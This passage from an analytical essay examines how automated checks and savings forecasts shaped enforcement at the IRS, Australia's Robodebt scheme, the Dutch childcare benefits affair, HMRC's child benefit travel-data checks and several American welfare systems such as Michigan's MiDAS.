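The researchers then used the random audits to simulate different selection rules. The IRS has said publicly that the model behind its main EITC audit programme looks for overclaiming of refundable credits, which are paid out even when they exceed the tax a person owes. In the simulations, targeting these overclaims selected Black claimants more often than other claimants, while targeting all unpaid tax selected them less often. Many of the largest underreporters had hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the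 credit. These people were disproportionately not Black, and only part of what they owed came from overclaiming the credit.

The choice of target therefore matters even if a model never sees anyone's race, but it is not the only cause of the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that the IRS model predicts errors less well for some groups than others. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* also mentions the possibility that Black taxpayers disproportionately use tax preparers who submit many improper claims and whose returns may attract extra scrutiny.

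Black and colleagues asked a related question about income. They trained models on about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, had each model rank taxpayers, and selected the top 0.644 per cent, the average share audited in those years. Some models predicted whether a person had underpaid by at least $200, and others predicted the amount underpaid.

| Model | What it predicts | Tax found | Audits finding no significant error | Cost |
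|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, similar to the IRS's traditional one | Likelihood | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| More flexible model | Likelihood | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| More flexible model | Amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The flexible model that predicted how likely a return was to contain an error was the most accurate at that task but raised the least money. It selected no one in the top fifth of incomes, because its predictions were more certain for small errors at lower incomes. When the same kind of model predicted the size of the error instead, it raised more than three times as much and moved audits toward high earners. An agency that judged models by how rarely they selected honest taxpayers for audit would choose the one that raised the least money.

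Predicting the amount also made the audits six times as expensive. Black and colleagues therefore ran another simulation with a fixed budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time. When they selected the returns with the highest ratio of predicted gain to cost, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income people, whichever model they used. So a better prediction target does not help much if the agency then picks cases by that ratio.

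### The return on another dollar

Cheap audits may not be the best use of public money. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) combines the IRS's internal accounts with records of individual audits. It estimates that another dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

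Most of that money comes in the years after an audit. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, two of the researchers, report that an average dollar spent on audits initially raised only $2.17. But random audits showed that people pay more tax afterwards, and Boning and colleagues found that this brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself. They also studied the 40 per cent fall in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014, and found that the audits the IRS gave up would have returned more per dollar than the average audit, because they would have cost less than average to add.

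These results do not directly contradict Rettig because they concern in-person audits, as Trostle (2023) notes in *Costs and benefits of tax audits*. Most EITC audits are done by letter, and letters might still raise more per dollar than a visit to someone with the same income. But the fixed-budget simulation by Black and colleagues probably overstates the return on cheap audits. It combines the cost of ordinary IRS audits with the yield of thorough random ones, and a letter about one credit would miss much of what a line-by-line audit finds.

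The IRS also has a reason to care more about cost than the public does. Its spending comes out of a budget set by Congress, while the tax it recovers goes to the Treasury. An audit that costs $10,000 and recovers $100,000 gains the government $90,000 but leaves the IRS with $10,000 less to spend.

### Cheap cases, missing staff and improper payments

The Congressional Research Service (2022) found that the audit rate for EITC returns fell by about 44 per cent between 2010 and 2017, while the rate for other returns fell by 57 per cent. If the IRS had merely reallocated its effort toward a task that had become cheaper, as in the worked model, it should have done more EITC audits, not fewer. Reallocation can explain why the IRS preferred cheap cases when it had to choose, but not why it cut both kinds of audit.

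Cuts in funding and staff losses better explain the general decline. GAO reports that enforcement funding fell by about 29 per cent between 2010 and 2018, after inflation, and that audit rates fell at every income level. Staff losses also help explain why audits of high earners fell most. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of examiners who worked by letter fell by 15 per cent, while the number who worked in person fell by 25 to 40 per cent. Audits of high earners were already expensive, and they became more so when experienced examiners left and colleagues had to take over their unfinished cases. This helped to more than double the hours spent on an average audit of someone with an income of at least $200,000.

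Neither cause explains why the IRS looked for overclaimed credits among EITC claimants rather than for all unpaid tax. Pressure over improper payments is a plausible explanation. Federal agencies have to report how much they pay out wrongly. A credit paid to the wrong person counts toward that figure, but income that a business owner hides does not. The Bipartisan Policy Center puts the EITC's improper payment rate at 24 per cent in 2020 and 32 per cent in 2022, rates that would look bad to an oversight committee. Yet by GAO's figures, errors in EITC claims made up only 6 per cent of the total gap between tax owed and tax paid on time in 2011 to 2013.

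Elzayn and colleagues call the focus on credits a policy decision, but they do not trace it to a particular demand from Congress. Cost is another possible explanation, since looking for all unpaid tax would mean more audits of business income, which take longer. Congress was also divided. Republicans had driven the budget cuts since 2011, while Wyden, a Democrat, wanted fewer audits of the poor.

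Under the attribution test, the prediction software is less likely to be the cause than it first appears. In the simulation, the simple model that resembled the IRS's traditional one selected more people as income rose, so its scores alone would not have concentrated audits on people with low incomes. The automation of the audits themselves mattered more, because it helped determine which work continued as political decisions shrank the agency. IRS officials told GAO that they could continue lower-income audits with fewer staff because those audits were more automated.

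### What changed after 2023

Elzayn and colleagues released an early version of their study in 2023, and the IRS committed to re-examining the causes of the disparity, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved*. That promise is easy to keep, so the number of audits is a better test. The IRS entered fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, with extra money from the Inflation Reduction Act and a strategy of focusing on high incomes and complex returns. If its officials had come to value EITC audits for their own sake, they could have afforded to keep doing them.

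The IRS has sharply cut its EITC audits. Wyden counted 382,000 in 2018, and TRAC's *IRS Audits Poorest Families at Five Times the Rate for Everyone Else* reports about 307,000 in fiscal year 2021. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS closed 93,857. The definitions behind these counts may differ slightly, but not by enough to explain such a fall.

The timing suggests that the IRS chose to audit fewer EITC returns, rather than that it lacked staff. It has audited 0.8 per cent of EITC returns for 2022 but only 0.3 per cent of those for 2023. People filed most of the returns for 2023 in early 2024, when the agency had been hiring. The 2023 figure could still rise, but probably not by much, because most EITC audits start before the refund goes out. Meanwhile, the IRS started 58,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal year 2024, up from about 35,000 the year before, according to Taxgirl's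 *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an account of a report by the tax inspector general.

The emphasis on the EITC therefore fails the persistence test, which counts against a lasting goal shift. The preference for auditing by letter has lasted longer. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS used letters for 84 per cent of the audits it closed of people with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million. For people with incomes above $500,000, the average extra tax recommended was about $9,800 in a letter audit and about $43,800 in a field audit. Field examiners presumably get the more complicated returns, so the IRS could not raise four times as much just by replacing letter audits with field audits. Still, it seems to have met the demand for more audits of high earners partly with the kind of audit it already found easiest. That may be a mild form of reverse adaptation, or a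 reasonable way to use new staff who had not yet learned to do harder audits.

Some difficult audits became rarer despite the extra money. The IRS started 6,709 audits of partnerships in fiscal year 2023 and only 2,285 the next year, although it was hiring. The inspector general blamed a reorganisation and delays in training, among other things.

The IRS workforce then shrank again, by 25 per cent according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from the tax inspector general's office (TIGTA). Auditing and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, fewer than before the hiring began. In March 2025, the division that handles small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening audits for the rest of the fiscal year. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by about a quarter that year and those of everyone else by about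 a fifth, a milder version of the pattern in the 2010s. The extra enforcement money ran out on 31 December 2025, and the IRS expects to spend 29 per cent less on enforcement in fiscal year 2026.

The IRS hopes that better software will make up for some of these losses. In *What does an AI-driven IRS mean for small accounting firms?*, Rinehimer (2026) warns accountants that the IRS is no longer the agency their clients dealt with a year ago. Because the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, outsiders cannot check whether its new models predict the likelihood of an error or the amount of unpaid tax. In the simulation by Black and colleagues, a model that predicted the likelihood of an error more accurately halved the tax found. GAO has reported potential unintended bias in some of the IRS's selection methods and recommended changes, according to Financial Planning's *Enhancing equity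 in tax audits*.

A newer risk comes from automating collection rather than audits. In February 2024 the IRS restarted several kinds of automated notices, including reminders to people who had not paid tax they were known to owe. Collection work of this kind brought in 84 per cent of enforcement revenue between fiscal years 2023 and 2025. But the IRS estimates that 77 per cent of the tax gap for 2022 came from underreporting, which a payment reminder cannot detect. In fiscal year 2025, revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent while total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 per cent. A legislator who looked only at the total would hardly notice that the IRS was finding much less hidden income.

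## Promising savings from automated checks: Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Governments sometimes list the expected recoveries from a new check as savings in the budget, whereas the IRS counts the revenue from its audits after the money arrives. Counting the money in advance could shift an agency's working goal. An agency that matches two databases can forecast its recoveries by multiplying the number of discrepancies by an average recovery. The finance ministry puts the forecast in the budget, and the agency then has to produce the money. If overpayments are rarer than it expected, the agency can admit the shortfall, check more people or accept weaker evidence.

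Finance ministries forecast savings from many kinds of measures, so a forecast alone is weak evidence that anyone's goals have changed. Stronger evidence would be officials changing a check to protect the forecast savings, or continuing to run it after learning that its results were wrong. Official inquiries into Australia's Robodebt scheme, Dutch childcare benefits and British child benefit make it possible to look for such evidence.

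### How a correct claim became a debt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover overpaid welfare benefits. DHS compared the earnings claimants had reported to it with those employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but employers had reported a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Unless a claimant supplied better information, the scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights, which officials called averaging or smoothing.

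Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then stops work, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight.

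| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$300 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the student builds up a debt of A$2,600, although DHS had paid her exactly what she was due. A 10 per cent penalty could raise it to A$2,860. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier, though DHS had told people on its website to keep them for six months.

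Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to meet this condition, because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

### From a backlog to a budget saving

DHS had compared these records for years, but only to choose whom to investigate. According to the Royal Commission's overview, quoted in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the claimant and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the tax figures could establish a debt unless the claimant disproved them.

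The idea came from the files that nobody had time to review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes internal emails from late 2014, when DHS was discussing proposals for the next budget with the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. After a meeting on 14 October, a DHS manager wrote that they had considered the many matches the department created "with no capacity to complete". A colleague counted 866,857 of them over three financial years. DHS could review about 30,000 a year, so clearing them by the old method would have taken almost 29 years.

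In November, Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of this work, guessed that the savings would approach A$1 billion over four years and suspected that the measure would have to cover its own costs. A draft budget proposal in December gave the exact number of files but had only a row of x's for the savings, so the size of the backlog was settled before the official forecast.

DSS doubted almost immediately that averaging was lawful. On 7 November, one of its policy officials advised that the method was inconsistent with the legislation and that DSS could not let a debt calculated this way reach a tribunal. A DSS lawyer gave similar but more cautious advice on 18 December. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop it further. By 3 March, the budget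 proposal no longer mentioned averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The forecast had barely changed. DHS had estimated savings of A$1.2 billion in February, and the figure in the March proposal was A$1.1 billion from the same 866,857 files. The Royal Commission therefore did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped or had become lawful.

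The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had acted corruptly by misleading DSS officials into thinking that the scheme would not use averaging. But it accepted that two of his colleagues honestly saw nothing new in the method, because compliance officers had long averaged earnings as a last resort. Unlike the scheme, those officers had first looked for better evidence. The Commission also blamed a senior DHS official for pressing staff to deliver the scheme within unrealistic deadlines and early cost predictions, despite clear concerns that called for independent legal advice. This is the most direct evidence that a forecast influenced how officials treated the law, although the deadlines may have mattered as much as the forecast.

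### What officials did when they learned of the errors

The predicted savings depended on taking people out of the process. DHS left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that recipients would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so DHS could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. It still went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

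By then the press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the problem to the minister. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or drastically revised it then. Instead, ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the system had not changed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, misled his office about the earlier legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also judged this conduct corrupt. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 was favourable on the main point, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

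DHS also learned of the error from individual cases. When the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, DHS corrected that person's debt but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, but the departments never had the draft finalised. In 2019, Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, and DHS recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, much as the DSS policy official had predicted five years earlier. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that such debts had no adequate basis.

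*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* records that the government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, it settled a class action with terms that included A$112 million in compensation, but more than half the recipients got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme lost money even before these payments. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that it cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, while successive budgets had promised savings of A$4.7 billion.

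Robodebt meets the persistence test better than Universal Credit or the IRS's audits of poor families. When the online system failed, DHS hired large numbers of short-term staff to keep the scheme running rather than go back to reviewing the most suspicious files. The government had also extended the scheme twice, to cover five more years of earnings.

But officials continued even after it was clear that the savings would never arrive, so the forecast cannot fully explain why they kept the scheme going. By 2017, stopping would have meant admitting that ministers had defended unlawful debts, and probably refunding them. Those were strong reasons to continue whether or not anyone still valued what the scheme did. The courts eventually forced the government to stop, and it did not try to bring averaging back by changing the law.

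### Dutch childcare benefits: a small mistake and a large debt

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and can demand it back later. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay ruinous sums. It read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit for the year. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a mother who could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share would have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

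From 2013, the authority also used a risk-scoring model to select applications for officials to check. The model was trained on earlier cases, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It influenced which parents came under suspicion but did not determine how much they had to repay for a mistake. A parent selected at random would have faced the same €10,000 demand. In some of the worst cases, investigators needed no algorithm because they suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of its customers as a group.

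A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), established what had happened to the parents and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The Dutch government called the affair a black page in its history and resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined why it had happened and held all three branches of government responsible. Parliament passed poor laws and limited access to justice, agencies acted unlawfully, and administrative judges ignored consequences they knew about.

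The second inquiry also described a financial incentive much like the one in the three-step sequence. Governments had cut the budgets of the agencies that paid benefits, believing this would do no harm. The agencies then began to justify anti-fraud work with "business cases", in which the money they recovered had to pay for the checks. The committee concluded that this gave them a reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none. An all-or-nothing rule makes the business case much stronger, because the agency recovers €10,000 over a €500 error.

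This is good evidence that a need to recover money can distort an agency's working goal, but weak evidence that automation created the need. A legal rule made the recoveries large, and budget cuts made the agencies need them. The committee did find that computers gave the government new ways to monitor people and led it to want more data, and that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores made the harm worse. So the algorithm probably affected which families suffered, and perhaps how many, more than it affected the tax authority's goal.

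The committee warned in 2024 that the underlying patterns remained and that further scandals could follow. If so, the purpose remained after the scoring model was gone, mainly because the laws and incentives behind it were still in place. The committee wanted parliament to abolish the benefits system, which suggests it did not think better software would be enough.

### British child benefit: a forecast from a pilot

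HMRC, the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and may have no contact with them between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Some families move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2021, it began discussing using the Home Office's records of international travel to find them. The Home Office warned that these records alone could not show where someone lived. They come mainly from information that passengers give before a journey, so they include people who cancelled their trips.

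HMRC tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then removed people whose payroll tax records suggested they still had a job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 while it investigated, and judged 61 per cent of them ineligible.

These results made the savings look easy to predict. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC expected to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years and save £366 million. Scaling up the pilot's 2,245 ineligible claims to 6.9 million families gives about 77,000, close to HMRC's forecast. HMRC expected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually ask for at least £3. The Treasury funded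 extra staff in the October 2024 budget based on interim results, before the pilot had ended. The board that oversees this kind of data sharing did not recommend a wider rollout until the following summer.

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Because checking payroll records required judgement, officials at a workshop in May 2025 decided to move that check to the end of the process, after HMRC had stopped the payments. HMRC also sent most families a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. The Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of one, which made HMRC more likely to question a family about a trip taken before the child was born.

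HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families between August and October 2025. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot, counting everyone whom the travel records had flagged and HMRC had investigated:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Families investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 13% | 22% |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 34% | 37% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
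| Payroll check | Before any suspension | After suspension |

The lower proportion of ineligible families in the rollout does not prove that the travel data had become less accurate, because after the complaints began HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and some ineligible claimants may have got through. But the method clearly worked badly for residents of Northern Ireland. Many had flown out of Belfast and come home through the Republic of Ireland, and HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 of the 826 residents it had investigated were eligible.

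In all, HMRC stopped payments to about 14,400 families who were entitled to them, according to a September 2026 letter from its chief executive, Marks (2026). The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* had put the number at more than 17,000. That figure was probably too high because HMRC had closed the cases of eligible families first.

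The first rollout saved about £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year. Both figures come to a little over £6,000 per ineligible claim, so the shortfall came from finding fewer such claims than expected.

HMRC said it dropped the payroll check because of staffing, and the National Audit Office did not find that anyone dropped it to meet the forecast. But HMRC could have waited for the experienced staff, and an agency that has promised savings from a particular year has a reason not to wait. The problem was also harder to see because HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but had no direct measure of how the process affected families.

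HMRC corrected the process much faster than DHS had. Within two to four weeks of noticing the problem, it stopped opening new cases, brought back a simpler payroll check and began restoring payments. When it started again in March 2026, it checked payroll records first and gave families at least a month to reply before suspending payments. HMRC made these changes even though they reduced the number of cases it could handle, which counts against the idea that stopping payments had become a goal in itself.

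The forecast still affects what HMRC does. In his letter, Marks told MPs that the savings would fall below the £350 million in the 2024 budget and that HMRC was revising the process with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal was to search a longer period for people who might have left the country. HMRC promised safeguards this time, including one for absences that predated the claim, and a longer search may well find more people who should not be receiving the benefit. But HMRC's chief executive still explained a change to the check by the need to recover promised savings, which is a mild form of the sequence's third step.

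### Did ministers want the savings first?

A simpler explanation for all three cases is that politicians wanted to save money or look tough, and automation was only the means officials used. Considerable evidence from Australia supports this. The coalition that won the 2013 election had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. In July 2014, Kevin Andrews, then the social services minister, proposed a government-wide strategy for recovering debts, including data matching. He also told the prime minister that he was exploring a budget measure on fraud and overpayments. Morrison, who succeeded him that December, soon promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

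Politicians in the other two countries wanted similar things. The Dutch committee concluded that members of parliament and journalists had helped drive the tougher fraud policy. In Britain, the October 2024 budget included what the Treasury called the biggest package in recent history against welfare fraud and error. Civil Service World's *DWP and HMRC get Budget boost for more counter-fraud and tax-debt staff* reports that the package was supposed to save £4.3 billion in 2029–30, and that the budget also funded 180 extra HMRC staff to work on child benefit and tax-free childcare.

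None of the harmful rules needed a computer, either. DHS ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, in which staff relied on the same tax figures when a claimant did not respond. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was set by law, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff made every decision to suspend or end a payment. Even the savings forecast does not require automation, since a finance ministry can also count savings from hiring more inspectors.

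The order of events in Australia suggests that politics led the government to look for debts, and that the data matches it already had led it to look in old earnings records. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that a DHS document from June 2014 already contained the scheme's essential features. That was after the election, but a month before Andrews proposed his strategy and six months before Morrison took over. Officials said Morrison had never asked them to avoid changing the law when they spoke to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared him of corruption. The general demand for savings came first, and officials met it with a proposal built around their backlog of matches. The matches also explain how DHS could promise 866,857 reviews when its staff could do only 30,000 a year.

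In the Netherlands, the politics preceded the technology in almost every respect. The committee traced some of the flaws in the law back nearly two decades, to well before the risk-scoring model. It is hard to argue that buying a tool for finding suspects made the tax authority harsh, because judges, legislators and budget officials had already made harshness lawful and profitable.

In Britain the tool came before the savings forecast. HMRC was negotiating for the travel records three years before the 2024 budget, under a different government, and the pilot's results then supplied the forecast. This is the order that the three-step sequence predicts. But HMRC was always supposed to stop paying people who had moved away, and the travel data made them easier to find, so most of the extra activity was reallocation. HMRC now has a sum to recover as well as a rule to enforce, and that change might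 amount to more than reallocation.

If the forecast is the weak point, someone outside the agency needs to test it before it enters the budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian agencies document the assumptions behind their forecast savings from such schemes and give them to the finance department to examine. Robodebt's forecast would probably have failed that examination, because it assumed that hundreds of thousands of unreviewed files contained large debts. Staff had already picked out the most suspicious files from each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money.

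## Why benefit systems move from support to control: six American cases

Forecast savings gave Australian officials a reason to keep Robodebt running after they knew about its errors. Dedyaev thinks a similar pressure acts on welfare software in general. In his study of six American state and county systems, he argues that routine budget politics pushes such software from helping claimants toward policing them. He calls this a ratchet because he thinks only something as forceful as a lawsuit, a new law or a public scandal can push the software back.

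### How the study works

Dedyaev drew on 52 documents, including audits, court rulings, budget reports and press investigations. He described the systems at fourteen points in total and asked the same six questions each time. Did the system do what its operators said it was for? How well could people appeal? Did the law tie their rights to its output? Where did a human take part in the decision? Which results did the agency advertise? Who bore the consequences of a false positive?

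Dedyaev's main indicator is who pays for an agency's mistakes. If an unemployment agency wrongly labels a claimant a fraud and takes her tax refund, she pays, which counts as control. If a county wrongly predicts that a man will lose his home and sends him rent money, the county pays, which counts as support. This indicator is useful because an agency can't change its score by describing itself more kindly.

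He attributes the drift to what agencies can count. They can easily report money saved and violations found in a budget request, but they can't count the evictions they prevented. Legislators therefore reward control, even if they never decide to favor it over support.

Dedyaev also said in advance that it would count against his argument if an agency moved back toward support through ordinary management, without being forced from outside, or if agencies regularly won as much political credit for preventing harm as for saving money.

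| System | What it does | Movement that Dedyaev reports |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan (MiDAS) | Handles unemployment claims and looks for fraud | Toward control, then partly back |
| New York | Looks for fraud in unemployment claims | Toward control |
| Illinois | Assigns Medicaid patients to health plans | Toward control |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Scores reports about children at risk | None |
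| Washington | Scores risks for young people leaving foster care | Further toward support |
| Los Angeles County | Predicts who will become homeless | None |

### MiDAS: when did the control begin?

Michigan replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with MiDAS in October 2013. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data among the goals. The software searched claimants' records for discrepancies, sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, and used logic trees to decide whether they had committed fraud. A claimant who did not return the questionnaire was found to have committed fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency could then seize tax refunds and wages.

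Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), had collected unemployment benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had deceived it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it later returned his money.

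The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. That makes about 44,000 wrong findings. Some people had more than one case, so Dedyaev's figure of roughly 40,000 falsely accused people is plausible. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In others, the agency had used an employer's quarterly wage total and assumed earnings in weeks when the person had none, much as Robodebt did.

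Dedyaev believes that MiDAS began as a support system and turned into a control system. He compares the system at its launch in 2013 with the automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. But those findings began in October 2013, the month of the launch, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. While contractors were still developing the software, the agency also wanted it to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. So Dedyaev may have recorded a gap between what officials promised and what they had ordered, rather than a change over time.

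The agency's interest in fraud also predated the software. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that the state's auditor had criticised the agency for missing overpayments and fraud during the recession, at a cost of $260 million.

### What took nine years

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered staff to switch off the automated findings around August 2015, after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Switching them off therefore took one administrative decision, less than two years after the launch. This complicates Dedyaev's contrast between the single administrative decision that started the findings and the nine years it took to undo them.

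Three months later, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules. Dedyaev treats the 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit as the first step in the reversal, but the state agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that the settlement codified practices it had already adopted. Compensation, however, took nine years. Bauserman sued in September 2015, the state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people in his position could seek damages, and a court approved the $20 million settlement in 2024.

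Moffet-Massey's order comes close to the managerial reversal that Dedyaev said would count against his theory. The example is imperfect because MiDAS had already received bad press and federal officials began reviewing the agency at about the same time. She also kept defending the practice after stopping it, telling the Department of Labor in September 2015 that her staff had found no rule against automated findings.

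The costs don't support the contrast very well either. MiDAS cost $47 million, more than twice the settlement. Starting the automated findings was cheap only because the state was paying for the software anyway.

Dedyaev's explanation is better supported than his chronology. The fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature then took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. A legislature that spends penalties has a reason to want more of them. But it took the money more than a year after the automated findings had ended, so the transfer cannot explain why they began.

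The agency's publicity has followed its most recent scandal. In 2017, after the false accusations, it announced more than $20.8 million in refunds and promised better customer service. By the end of 2023, after a wave of pandemic fraud, it was advertising a new anti-fraud bureau, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that another state audit found the agency might have missed the chance to charge a further $840 million in penalties. Outside scrutiny can evidently push an agency toward control as well as away from it.

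### New York's $36 billion

In February 2021, New York legislators asked the state's labor commissioner, Roberta Reardon, how much her department had paid on fraudulent unemployment claims. She declined to give an estimate but said the department had stopped $36 billion in fraudulent claims, according to the Empire Center. When the State Comptroller's auditors later asked for evidence, the department provided none that supported the figure and refused to hand over the data they needed to calculate its losses, Newsday reported. So the auditors applied a federal estimate of the fraud rate, 14.48 per cent, to the $76.3 billion the state had paid in a year, and arrived at about $11 billion, according to Ballotpedia News' *New York audit indicates over $11 billion in unemployment insurance was stolen*.

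Dedyaev considers this the clearest sign of his mechanism, because the department publicised a control figure that it could not document. The figure also exposes a weakness in his explanation. Prevented fraud is as hard to measure as a prevented eviction, because both are events that did not happen. An agency can produce a number by adding up the value of every claim it blocked. If New York did that, each honest claimant it wrongly turned away increased the total. Control figures may then be popular because officials can produce them easily and people rarely check them, not because control is easier to measure.

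Dedyaev also reports that the department's public case included no figures about support. Yet when CNYBJ, a business journal, asked for a response to the audit, the department began by calling its system "a critical lifeline for nearly 5 million New Yorkers". The number of people reached is one of the support measures in Dedyaev's coding scheme.

His evidence for drift in New York is that an emergency tool from 2020 became permanent. The department included a new detection system in a four-year modernisation plan and extended the tool to a neighbouring programme. Appeals also got harder, and the department could find fraud without proving intent. He treats the Comptroller's audit as outside criticism that was too weak to reverse any of this. But according to WLEA's *State Comptroller* (2022), the Comptroller mainly complained that weak oversight had contributed to billions of dollars in improper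 payments. Following the Comptroller's advice would have meant tighter controls. Legislators wanted fraud figures too. *Statement from Senator George Borrello* (2021) attacked the department for withholding them, although it also complained that claimants were waiting too long.

### Los Angeles: a system with no penalties

Los Angeles County launched its Homelessness Prevention Unit in 2021. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built a model that uses county records of psychiatric admissions, arrests and other events to find people with about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless within 18 months, according to LAist. Staff contact a random selection of them and offer a case manager and financial help averaging $6,469. If the model's estimate is right, about three-quarters of these people would have kept their homes without help. The county accepts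 this and spends a little over $12,000 on each household it enrols.

A randomised trial of the programme began in February 2023, but its results are not due until 2027, according to the California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit*. The best evidence so far is *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025), which compared 335 people who enrolled during the pilot with 1,285 whom staff tried but failed to enrol, adjusting for known differences between the groups.

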